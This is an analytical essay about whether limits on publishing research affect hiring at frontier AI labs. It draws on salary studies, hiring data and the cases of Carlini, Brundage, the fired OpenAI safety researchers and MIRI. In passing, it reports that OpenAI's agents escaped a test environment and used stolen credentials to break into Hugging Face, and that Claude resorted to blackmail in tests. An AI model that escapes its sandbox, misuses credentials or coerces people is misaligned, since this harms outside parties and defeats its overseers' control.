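A direct test would need one employer to offer similar researchers the same project, colleagues, computers and salary, but allow only half of them to publish. The employer would then raise the salary offered to the other half until equal numbers in each group accepted. No employer has an obvious reason to run such an experiment, and the studies of biologists and AI researchers each lack at least one part of it. Stern used real offers for jobs that were not otherwise identical, while Sauermann and Roach used hypothetical jobs so that they could keep everything else the same. In the two studies of AI careers, the employer, the work and the salary all changed at once.

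Even a perfect estimate of the pay premium for a complete publication ban would not cover the partial restrictions that a joint AI project is most likely to consider. Stern's survey asked a yes-or-no question about whether a job gave permission to publish in refereed journals. A firm could have counted as open whether it cleared papers within a week or took a year, and even if it deleted awkward findings. A project that released safety papers and withheld the rest would fall between his two categories. The premium it had to pay might be close to zero for a safety researcher and close to that of a full ban for someone who works on training methods.

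Stern's estimate of 31 percent comes to about $19,000 on the average salary of $62,000 in his study. Applied to the $1.94 million earned by the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry in 2021, it would be about $600,000. The percentage in his equation is appropriate if the value of publishing rises in proportion to ability and pay. But top AI salaries have risen because the work became more profitable, which does not necessarily make writing a paper more satisfying. If the value of publishing has stayed closer to a fixed sum, even $40,000 or $50,000 a year would be trivial to a company that pays millions, but it would matter much more to a government laboratory that pays civil service salaries.

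Researchers who are already rich might instead give up a larger share of their pay to publish. Someone with $20 million in the bank gains little from another $600,000, and money cannot buy them a place in the history of the field. The percentage from biologists in the 1990s could therefore be much too low for leading AI researchers if high pay has made money seem unimportant to them, or much too high if it has made papers seem unimportant.

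### When AI helps to write the papers

All these studies describe careers from before AI could do much of the work of producing a paper. Stern's biologists had to run their own experiments and write up the results, and the conference submissions date from 2017 to 2020. AI now helps write many papers. In October 2026 arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two a month.

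A paper is useful to a hiring committee only if strong researchers are more likely to have one than weak researchers. Suppose one candidate in five is strong. If 60 percent of strong candidates and 10 percent of the others have a paper at a leading conference, a candidate with such a paper has a 60 percent chance of being strong. Now suppose AI raises those shares to 90 and 50 percent. The chance falls to about 31 percent, not much better than the 20 percent for a candidate picked at random. A publication ban would then cost researchers less in future earnings, and those who publish mainly to get their next job should ask for less extra pay to accept one.

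The limit of two papers a month will probably do little to prevent this, because it still allows 24 a year, far more than most researchers wrote before AI could help. It also applies to each submitter, so ten colleagues who take turns submitting could post 240. The limit may keep moderators from being overwhelmed, but it doesn't make a paper better evidence of its author's ability.

As publication lists become less valuable, employers will rely more on other evidence, such as references and talks followed by hard questions. Closed laboratories can supply some of this evidence. Famous laboratories would benefit most, because having worked at one would count for more. The first recruits to an unknown government project would not have that advantage.

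Delaying publication may become riskier, however. In the earlier example of a 90-day embargo, the risk that a rival publishes first would rise from 12 to about 39 percent if AI let rival groups work four times as fast. Researchers who care about being first could therefore object more to an embargo, even as the number of papers on their résumé matters less.

Some researchers publish so that others can use their findings. AI does not make an important safety result less useful, but readers may miss it among thousands of routine papers. These researchers might then care more about help in getting the right people to read a paper than about permission to post it.

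Some papers will probably also stay scarce. An outsider with an excellent AI assistant can produce a competent paper on public data but cannot run experiments on a model that only one company has. A researcher with access to that model can still publish results that nobody else could obtain, and a hiring committee will know this. The extra pay that researchers would want for giving up publication may therefore fall for most scientists but hold steady for those inside the leading AI laboratories, whom a joint AI project would most need to recruit.

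## Publication rules and hiring at frontier AI labs

Sauermann and Roach asked PhD candidates to imagine a ban on publishing, but researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta faced real restrictions in 2025, when both labs made publishing harder, and had to decide whether to stay. DeepMind, once the first choice of many AI researchers, has also lost much of its lead in hiring. The new rules may have contributed, but the decline probably began before them, and most of the people who left went to other secretive labs.

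### Apple's change of policy in 2016

Ten years ago, companies used openness to hire AI researchers. Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* reported that Google and Facebook already let their staff publish. Apple banned its AI researchers from publishing, to protect anything it might later put in a product. According to Fortune (2016), the ban hurt Apple's ability to attract the best people.

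In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, who had joined Apple that October as its director of AI research, announced at a leading AI conference in Barcelona that the company would start publishing its AI research. His slide read "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes" (domain-b, *Apple to start publishing its AI research*, 2016). He said the aim was to attract and keep AI researchers (SiliconANGLE, *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research*, 2016). Apple published a paper before the end of the month.

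Apple valued secrecy more than most companies, so its managers must have thought the publication ban was driving away good recruits. Salakhutdinov announced the new policy about two months after he arrived and may have asked for it before he accepted the job, so his move may not show that a leading scientist was willing to join a closed company.

### What each lab allows

In early April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held some papers for six months and required several approvals before publication (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

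DeepMind's managers had an obvious commercial reason to restrict publication. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its competitors rely. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

DeepMind managers also held back papers for reasons that had little to do with trade secrets. Researchers said these papers included work showing that Google's models did badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Safety researchers often produce findings of this kind. DeepMind does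 publish safety research, including a long paper on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI. But supporters of selective publication describe it as releasing safety work by default, and a lab that blocks papers about flaws does not do this.

One scientist told the Financial Times that a publishing ban was a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left DeepMind because of its restrictions. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community.

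The embargo could also cause an author to lose credit for a discovery. If rivals reach the same result once every two years on average, a six-month wait gives them a 22 percent chance of publishing first.

DeepMind's staff have since objected to limits on what they can say as well as on what they can publish. Wilkins (2026) described growing frustration in the London office over legally binding restrictions on speech in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Some contracts appear to impose a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Google says that it does not apply the clause to former employees and has already fixed the problem in new hires' contracts, but researchers want it to change the old ones too (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*). Removing the clause would protect staff better than a promise not to enforce it, which a later manager could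 break.

OpenAI still publishes a lot. In the two weeks to 6 November 2026, its *Research* page listed an account of how the company monitors its models for misalignment, a test of how well AI agents handle laboratory data, a system that found and patched 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, and its models' results on famous mathematical problems. These publications cover what the models can do and how OpenAI monitors them, which a company can describe without explaining how it trains them.

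Former OpenAI employees give differing accounts of how free its researchers were to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former member of the technical staff who said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, could mostly publish what it liked. OpenAI has since disbanded the team. A former policy researcher said that getting approval had become harder over several years. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that the company's prominence made it "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). He also said the constraints had "become too much", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light*.

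In 2025 four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team (beSpacific, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. If the four are right, OpenAI was protecting its reputation rather than its secrets, since economists can publish such research without revealing anything about training methods.

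Staff may also be unsure what the rules are. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had violated its protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responded that colleagues now had to guess "where the line is" (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

Of the frontier labs, Anthropic has stated its publication rule most clearly. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Anthropic generally does not publish the first, capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The second, "alignment capabilities", develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. The third, "alignment science", tests whether those methods work and whether models really behave as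 intended. Anthropic wrote that it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research. Nicholas Carlini described much the same division when he joined the company in 2025.

Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy could reduce the extra pay it must offer researchers to accept limits on publishing. A researcher who fears rapid progress in AI may see a ban on capabilities papers as a reason to join, and would need no extra pay to accept it. The same researcher might object to an identical ban at a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors.

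According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. This openness has caused Anthropic some embarrassment. When it reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many news articles attacked Claude, according to one commenter on the post. Candidates have more reason to trust a policy of openness when they have seen the company keep to it despite bad press. Even so, managers can change the policy and habits that the two employees described.

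Some members of FAIR at Meta saw the extra review of their papers in 2025 as a new limit on their freedom, six people told The Information for *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Meta wanted FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors.

### DeepMind's shrinking lead

The most detailed figures on hiring come from Zeki Data, a British data company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki compiled the data from public information in August 2026, including research scientists and machine-learning engineers but excluding managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff.

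| Lab | People hired for each one who left | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Share of DeepMind's leavers who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% | – |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 14% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not given | 21% |

The last column covers people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis. DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. This was the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major lab in any region.

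A lab's ratio of hires to departures can fall because it hires fewer people, even if its researchers are no more likely to leave. For example, a lab that has 1,000 researchers and loses 50 a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 600 that year, but 2 if it hires 100.

For the same reason, Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per departure reflects its growth as much as its ability to keep people. If a lab grows by a fraction *g* in a year and loses a fraction *x* of its staff, it must hire *g* + *x*, so its ratio is (*g* + *x*)/*x*. If Anthropic grew at its average rate in 2025, it lost about 7 percent of its staff. OpenAI would have lost about 21 percent. But if Anthropic had grown only as fast as DeepMind and lost the same 7 percent, its ratio would have been slightly under 5.

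DeepMind's starting figure may also be too high. In April 2023, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Zeki found 12 arrivals for each departure in the quarter that began that month. If it counted people from Brain as arrivals, much of that peak came from the merger. The latest figure is based on incomplete data, because Zeki collected it before the third quarter of 2026 had ended and people can take weeks to announce a new job.

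DeepMind's share of European hiring depends on how fast its competitors grew. Zeki found that hiring across the sector grew by 23 percent a year after 2022. If European hiring grew at the same rate, every 100 hires in 2022–23 would have become about 186 three years later, and DeepMind's part would have gone from 49 to about 35. Its own hiring would have fallen by less than a third, while its share fell by more than three-fifths, with new competitors accounting for the rest of the fall.

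Still, the decline is probably real. In an earlier analysis, the investment firm SignalFire found that almost 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left in August.

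### Whether the rules caused the decline

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's hiring worsened as it tightened its publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research. Nolan's article gives the ratio for only two quarters, one almost two years before the Financial Times report and the other more than a year after it, so the ratio could have fallen steadily throughout or dropped before the rules changed.

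Other evidence suggests that researchers were leaving DeepMind before its new publication rules became public. Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, counted 16 former employees who had founded companies in the previous 12 months, compared with 7 the year before. One founder, who had spent seven years at DeepMind, said morale was low among some basic researchers because the lab was turning towards products. SignalFire published its figures in June 2025, two months after the Financial Times report, so most of the moves it counted must have happened before the new rules were public.

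The dates are not decisive, though, because the rules would have affected staff before the Financial Times revealed them in April 2025. ITdaily traces the change of course to the merger in 2023. Contracts that bar people from joining a competitor also delay some moves, so a researcher who resigned over the rules in the spring of 2025 might not have started at a rival lab until months later.

Staff who talked about the departures mostly gave other reasons. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that competitors were recruiting aggressively, staff were frustrated by Google's position in the AI race, morale was sinking, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer stock before they went public. Two weeks earlier, Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) had also described 60-hour weeks, repeated delays to a new Gemini model and anger over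 a Pentagon contract. None of the employees it quoted mentioned publishing. The Financial Times did find people who blamed the publication rules, but it was investigating those rules, so it was more likely to hear from people who minded them.

People who left because of publication rules might say that they left for money. Suppose a researcher earns $600,000 a year at DeepMind and would give up $180,000 a year to be able to publish. A rival that doesn't allow publishing offers $750,000. The researcher stays while DeepMind allows publishing, because the job is worth $780,000 to them. If DeepMind stops them publishing, the rival's offer is better by $150,000. The researcher then moves to a lab where they still can't publish, and truthfully says that it pays more.

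Offers of that size were common even before the rules changed. An investor told Smith in 2023 that recruiters were calling DeepMind's researchers with promises of $700,000 or $800,000. In the example, Google could have kept the researcher by paying another $150,000 a year, so the rules would have raised its salary bill without reducing its staff. Google did give some people large bonuses to stay, but Nolan's sources said these could not make up for burnout, which is a complaint about the work rather than the limits on publishing.

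At least 60 percent of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. People who trained language models at DeepMind faced a six-month wait to publish, and those who moved to Anthropic joined a lab that generally does not publish such work. Those who joined Meta arrived around the time it was tightening its own publication review. Safety researchers who moved to Anthropic may have gained some freedom to publish, but Zeki's figures do not separate them from the others who left.

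Anthropic's hiring is good evidence that secrecy about capabilities does not prevent a lab from recruiting. It has more than doubled its technical staff each year, growing faster than DeepMind while releasing less about how to make models more capable. Its recruits may have come for its stock, its mission or its lead in coding models, and might have been even keener if they could publish.

The same secrecy could do more harm at DeepMind than at Anthropic, because DeepMind changed its terms after people had joined. A former employee told Smith that the lab had "bought academia" by hiring professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed in universities. They had chosen DeepMind partly for its academic freedom. Anthropic's recruits knew its rule before they accepted, so anyone who disliked it could go elsewhere.

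But these academics lost more than the right to publish. A former engineer told Nolan that people hired before 2023 had expected to do research, but ended up building products for Google. Stern's biologists also seemed to care more about choosing their own projects than about permission to publish. If DeepMind had dropped its embargo but kept its researchers working on Gemini, many would still have had reason to leave.

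AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a partial test because an embargo on strategic generative AI papers would have affected its creators less than the people building Gemini. Yet 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left. That is about 11 percent a year since the paper appeared in 2021, which is not obviously an exodus. But PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that DeepMind also reassigned most of the original authors during the year to July 2026, some to Gemini projects and others to work such as nuclear fusion and drug discovery. A change in the work is a more likely cause of this team's departures than the embargo.

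Zeki also found that people who worked on large language models and on systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of leavers but 15.6 percent of joiners. Zeki calls this a net loss, but if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 12 of these specialists for every 100 departures, because about 19 left and 31 joined. Their share of the staff may be shrinking, as one would expect if the embargo were driving them out, but competitors are also keenest to hire them, which could explain the same change.

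On this evidence, the publication rules were at most a contributing cause of the decline. They probably mattered to some long-serving researchers and gave others one less reason to refuse a better offer. The turn towards products, the growth of well-funded competitors and the prospect of valuable stock explain more of it, and all three began before the Financial Times report.

### Leaving to found a lab

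Researchers who want to publish freely can start their own company. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that smaller research communities could set themselves apart from the American giants by being more open. If many researchers had left DeepMind and Meta in order to publish, some would probably have joined new labs that promised to let them.

In November 2025 Yann LeCun told colleagues that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company (Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). It would work on "world models", AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other data. His history makes a commitment to openness likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the people he hires will be free to publish. Meta also planned to be a partner in the company, and partners often want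 a say in what a company publishes.

His colleagues at FAIR had many other reasons to follow him. Former employees said FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams, according to Fortune's 2025 profile of LeCun. More than half of the researchers who wrote the first paper on Llama, Meta's language model, left within months of its publication, long before the extra review. Meta also cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, so some people who joined new labs that winter may not have chosen to leave.

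Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the closest to an open lab among those that have gained from DeepMind's decline. It lets outsiders download many of its models, and Zeki names it with Anthropic as a main beneficiary of DeepMind's falling share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But Arthur Mensch, who left DeepMind and co-founded Mistral, said he left because DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Another founder told Smith that a small company could release products and learn from users faster, and neither founder complained about limits on publishing. A company can also release a model while keeping its training methods secret, which leaves its researchers with less to publish than outsiders might think.

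More DeepMind researchers have founded labs since then. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left in 2024 to start Reflection AI. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work on game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Dean and three colleagues started Discovery Loop. Founders can decide what to publish, but they also choose their projects and own much of the company. Their first employees would be more useful to study because they own less stock and still work under someone else's rules.

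A new lab may also be unable to stay open for long. Ilya Sutskever expected openness to help OpenAI recruit only for a time, and a startup that has raised a billion dollars faces similar pressure to keep its methods secret once they become valuable. Researchers who join for the openness have reason to ask what will happen to the publication policy then.

### Data that could separate the causes

The best comparison would be between Gemini engineers on the same DeepMind teams who used to publish often and those who hardly ever did. Both groups have skills that competitors want, work long hours, and can get stock elsewhere, but those who published often lost much more under the new rules.

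Suppose that 8 percent of each group left in the year before the rules, and that 15 percent of the frequent authors and 12 percent of the others left in the year after. Departures would then have risen by 7 percentage points among the frequent authors and by 4 among the others. The 3-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the rules' effect, or 30 additional departures a year per 1,000 frequent authors. Competitors might have tried harder to recruit the frequent authors because they were better known, so the comparison would also need to account for each person's pay and outside offers.

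Google has most of this information, and outsiders could assemble some of it. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI by researchers at five AI companies and six universities. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025, and 1,178 of them are on safety and reliability. The collection ends just before the Financial Times report. Researchers who extended it could check whether DeepMind published fewer papers afterwards, and whether the authors whose papers stopped appearing were the ones who left.

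Quarterly departure figures would also help. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors in late 2025, months after the publication rules became public, but Google had fallen behind again by the summer of 2026. The rules were not relaxed in between. If departures slowed while Google was ahead and rose when it fell behind, its competitive position mattered more than the rules. A steady rise in departures from the spring of 2025 would suggest that the rules mattered more.

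Even complete records would leave out people who never applied, such as a new PhD who reads about the embargo and takes a university job. To count them, someone would have to ask candidates which jobs they ruled out or turned down, and what each employer would have let them publish.

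## What safety researchers have chosen and why

A few safety researchers have publicly explained why they left one employer or chose another. The clearest case is Nicholas Carlini's move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, which mostly supports the view that selective publication is enough to attract researchers. Others left or protested because of limits on what they could say about AI risks or whom they could talk to, and the right to publish papers would not have removed those limits.

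### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini studies how attackers can exploit machine-learning models. He joined Google Brain in 2018, after finishing his PhD, because he thought it was by far the best place for open research on the problems he considered most important. By March 2025 Google had merged Brain into DeepMind, and Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and direct managers. He called the job "otherwise-fantastic", so the approval process was probably his main reason for leaving. His departure supports the view that publication is essential, at least for him.

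His complaint came about a month before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's new rules, so that report did not prompt it. He was writing about security and privacy research, which supporters of selective publication expect a lab to release, not the generative AI papers that the embargo covered.

He cared about the wording of papers as well as their release. He wrote that scientific papers should be for scientists, without publicity or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He would not have been satisfied with a lab that released every safety paper on time but let lawyers soften the findings.

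Carlini said he had kept publishing at DeepMind only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A study that looked for DeepMind researchers whose papers had stopped appearing would have counted him as unaffected, even though he left because of the rules.

He then had to choose between joining Anthropic and starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He also briefly considered applying for a university post. A university or his own nonprofit would probably have let him publish more than Anthropic. He chose Anthropic mainly because he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before their release, and thought he could do this best at a company that trains them. His choice supports the view that publication is replaceable, because once he could publish his security research,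 access to the models mattered more to him than the freedom to publish anything else.

His other two reasons had nothing to do with openness. He thought he was better at technical work than at advising other people, which a professor or the head of a nonprofit has to do. He could also leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, whereas he would have felt bound to stay at a nonprofit or university for two or three years. Being able to leave early matters to anyone relying on an employer's promise. If a researcher sees a 30 percent chance that the promise is worthless, a two-month trial wastes 0.6 months on average, while a two-year commitment wastes about seven.

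Carlini accepted that Anthropic would not publish how it trains its best models. He also thought some people who work on security should be applying known methods to products instead of writing papers. If other safety researchers agree with him, a lab only needs to let its research staff publish their safety work. This is the strongest support in his case for the view that selective publication is enough.

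However, all three of his options would have let him publish security research, so nobody can tell from his choice what he would have done if Anthropic had refused to let him publish. He might have started the nonprofit or given up publishing to work on frontier models.

Carlini's case may also be a poor guide to what other researchers can expect. Before deciding, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and he admitted that he had received special treatment. A new graduate usually has to rely on the published policy. An employer can easily give private assurances to a few well-known people, but those assurances may last only as long as the managers who gave them stay. Carlini seemed aware of this risk. He wrote that a company's conduct depends on what its people want, advised readers never to trust a company completely, and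 committed himself for only one year.

### Brundage's wish for independence

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 wanting to publish more and to have readers believe him. In his six years there, he had led policy research and then advised executives on how ready the company and the world were for AI that could match the full range of human abilities. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* gives three reasons for his departure. He had too little time and freedom to work on all the topics he considered important, he wanted to be less biased, and he had already done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

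Press reports made Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI look more like a protest about publishing than his own post did. In *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, McKay named the publishing constraints and Brundage's wish for independence as the key factors, and eWeek's headline said he accused OpenAI of silencing research. Brundage thought it reasonable for companies to limit what their staff publish, and he had helped write several versions of the rules he now found too restrictive.

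Even if OpenAI had cleared every paper Brundage wrote without changing a word, he would not have been independent, and readers could still have suspected him of going easy on the company that paid him. Brundage also noted that people often dismiss warnings about rapid progress as hype when they come from the industry. The right to publish is therefore less useful to a policy researcher at a lab than at a nonprofit, because fewer readers will trust the work.

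Carlini and Brundage both objected to publication review, but Carlini joined another lab and Brundage left the industry, probably because their work had different requirements. Carlini needed to be near the models. Brundage expected to lose some information about the latest systems, but thought enough was public for him to make his case. He also suspected that policy research benefits from being done outside a lab more often than safety and security research does, and he still recommended OpenAI to most people who could work there.

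Researchers may also avoid a subject that no rule forbids. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. An employee who heard about this might decide not to write a critical paper, and the unwritten paper would not appear in the reviewers' records or on a list of rejected papers.

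### Talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The dispute over them was more about contact with outsiders than about publishing papers. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two independent safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

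According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. OpenAI publicly defended its decision the next day. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had managed programmes for the safety team.

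OpenAI blamed a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company says "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

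The researchers gave a different account in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Korbak and colleagues said she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

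OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide who is right. Each side may believe its own account. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak could have followed the rules as he understood them and still done something the company later judged a violation. Wang's case had little to do with outside evaluators on either account.

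None of the three complained that OpenAI had blocked a paper. An employer could let its staff publish every safety finding and still dismiss someone for what they told an evaluator. Contact with evaluators is also valuable because an evaluator with access to a company's records can publish what the company's staff are not allowed to. Employees who want the public to learn about a danger may be satisfied with that, even if the evaluator gets the credit.

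The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, to keep its models easy to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with outside organizations. According to NPR, a research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Clear rules about outside contacts would be a small burden for OpenAI and would let future recruits know what they were accepting.

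OpenAI dismissed all three researchers, so their earlier job moves are better evidence of what they would choose than their departures. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Korbak worked at Anthropic. All three then joined OpenAI, so its publication rules did not deter them. Korbak and colleagues did not explain these moves, but they wrote that being able to disagree openly and draw on independent experts was part of what had made OpenAI special. For them, being free to talk may have made up for some limits on publishing.

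### Warning the public

Some British staff at DeepMind have asked for the freedom to criticize the company and discuss AI's dangers in public. Two researchers resigned in October 2026 over its military work, and their colleagues then checked their own contracts for the same lifelong ban on criticism, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins, citing the Washington Post, reported that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said the public "deserves to know" about potential harms, and that leaks were often the only way people found out about them.

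The clause can undo part of what a right to publish achieves. Suppose a researcher finds that a model helps people plan break-ins, and DeepMind clears the paper. The researcher later leaves and tells a newspaper that managers ignored the finding for six months. That interview could breach the contract even though DeepMind allowed the paper. A researcher who publishes to build a reputation would hardly notice this restriction, but one who wants to protect the public might consider it worse than an embargo.

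Staff had to check their contracts in 2026, which suggests that some had not given the clause much attention when they signed. Candidates cannot turn down a job because of a condition they haven't noticed, so the clause may have deterred few or no recruits from joining DeepMind, even though it later angered people who had already joined. For the same reason, their decision to join does not show that they did not mind the restriction.

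Google has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but not from old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Candidates can still go elsewhere, so a company worried about recruitment would change new contracts first. But Google may simply have wanted to end the bad publicity.

Staff at other labs have spoken up without resigning. NPR reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Signing a joint letter is safer than giving an interview alone because a company can't easily fire hundreds of people. But the signers can only make a general demand together, and a researcher who knows of a particular danger still has to decide whether to describe it alone.

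Some people have left for reasons that publishing papers or making public statements would not address. David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. Although his job was to publish information about safety, he resigned in autumn 2026 and called for labs to be as careful as nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He complained that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety practices.

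Anthropic, which has the clearest policy of releasing safety research, also lost a researcher in 2026. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation, and the researcher left with dire warnings about AI's future, according to NPR. Selective publication may help a lab hire people who worry about AI, but those people may also be the first to leave when they think the lab's work has become too dangerous.

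### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, tested whether safety researchers would accept secrecy for the sake of safety when it announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results private. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, who wrote that results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. MIRI would usually decide to release results because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

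Under selective publication, papers stay private unless managers approve them. Publishing safety papers unless managers block them reverses that default, and the difference is largest when managers are busy. Suppose a team finishes ten safety papers a year, and its managers have time to consider only four. At most four come out if papers are private by default, while at least six come out if they are published by default, because the managers can block only the four they consider.

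In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI both explained why it would share less of its research and tried to persuade software engineers to join, so anyone who applied after reading it knew they would have less freedom to publish.

At the end of May 2019, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that the institute had gained three research staff since its 2017 fundraising appeal, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the programming language Haskell. It said MIRI's recruitment efforts were increasingly paying off. But MIRI had aimed to hire ten researchers during 2018 and 2019, and at an even pace it would have hired about seven by then. It now thought it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of the year, though nine or ten still seemed possible.

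The shortfall is weak evidence that secrecy put people off. MIRI announced the policy almost eleven months into the two-year period, so earlier candidates could have refused because of it only if they had heard about it privately. Good candidates may have been rare, or they may have preferred a company that paid more. The target was only ten, so a few different decisions would also have changed the result. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's step would be useful partly because it would generate data about the consequences, but MIRI's hiring produced very little such data.

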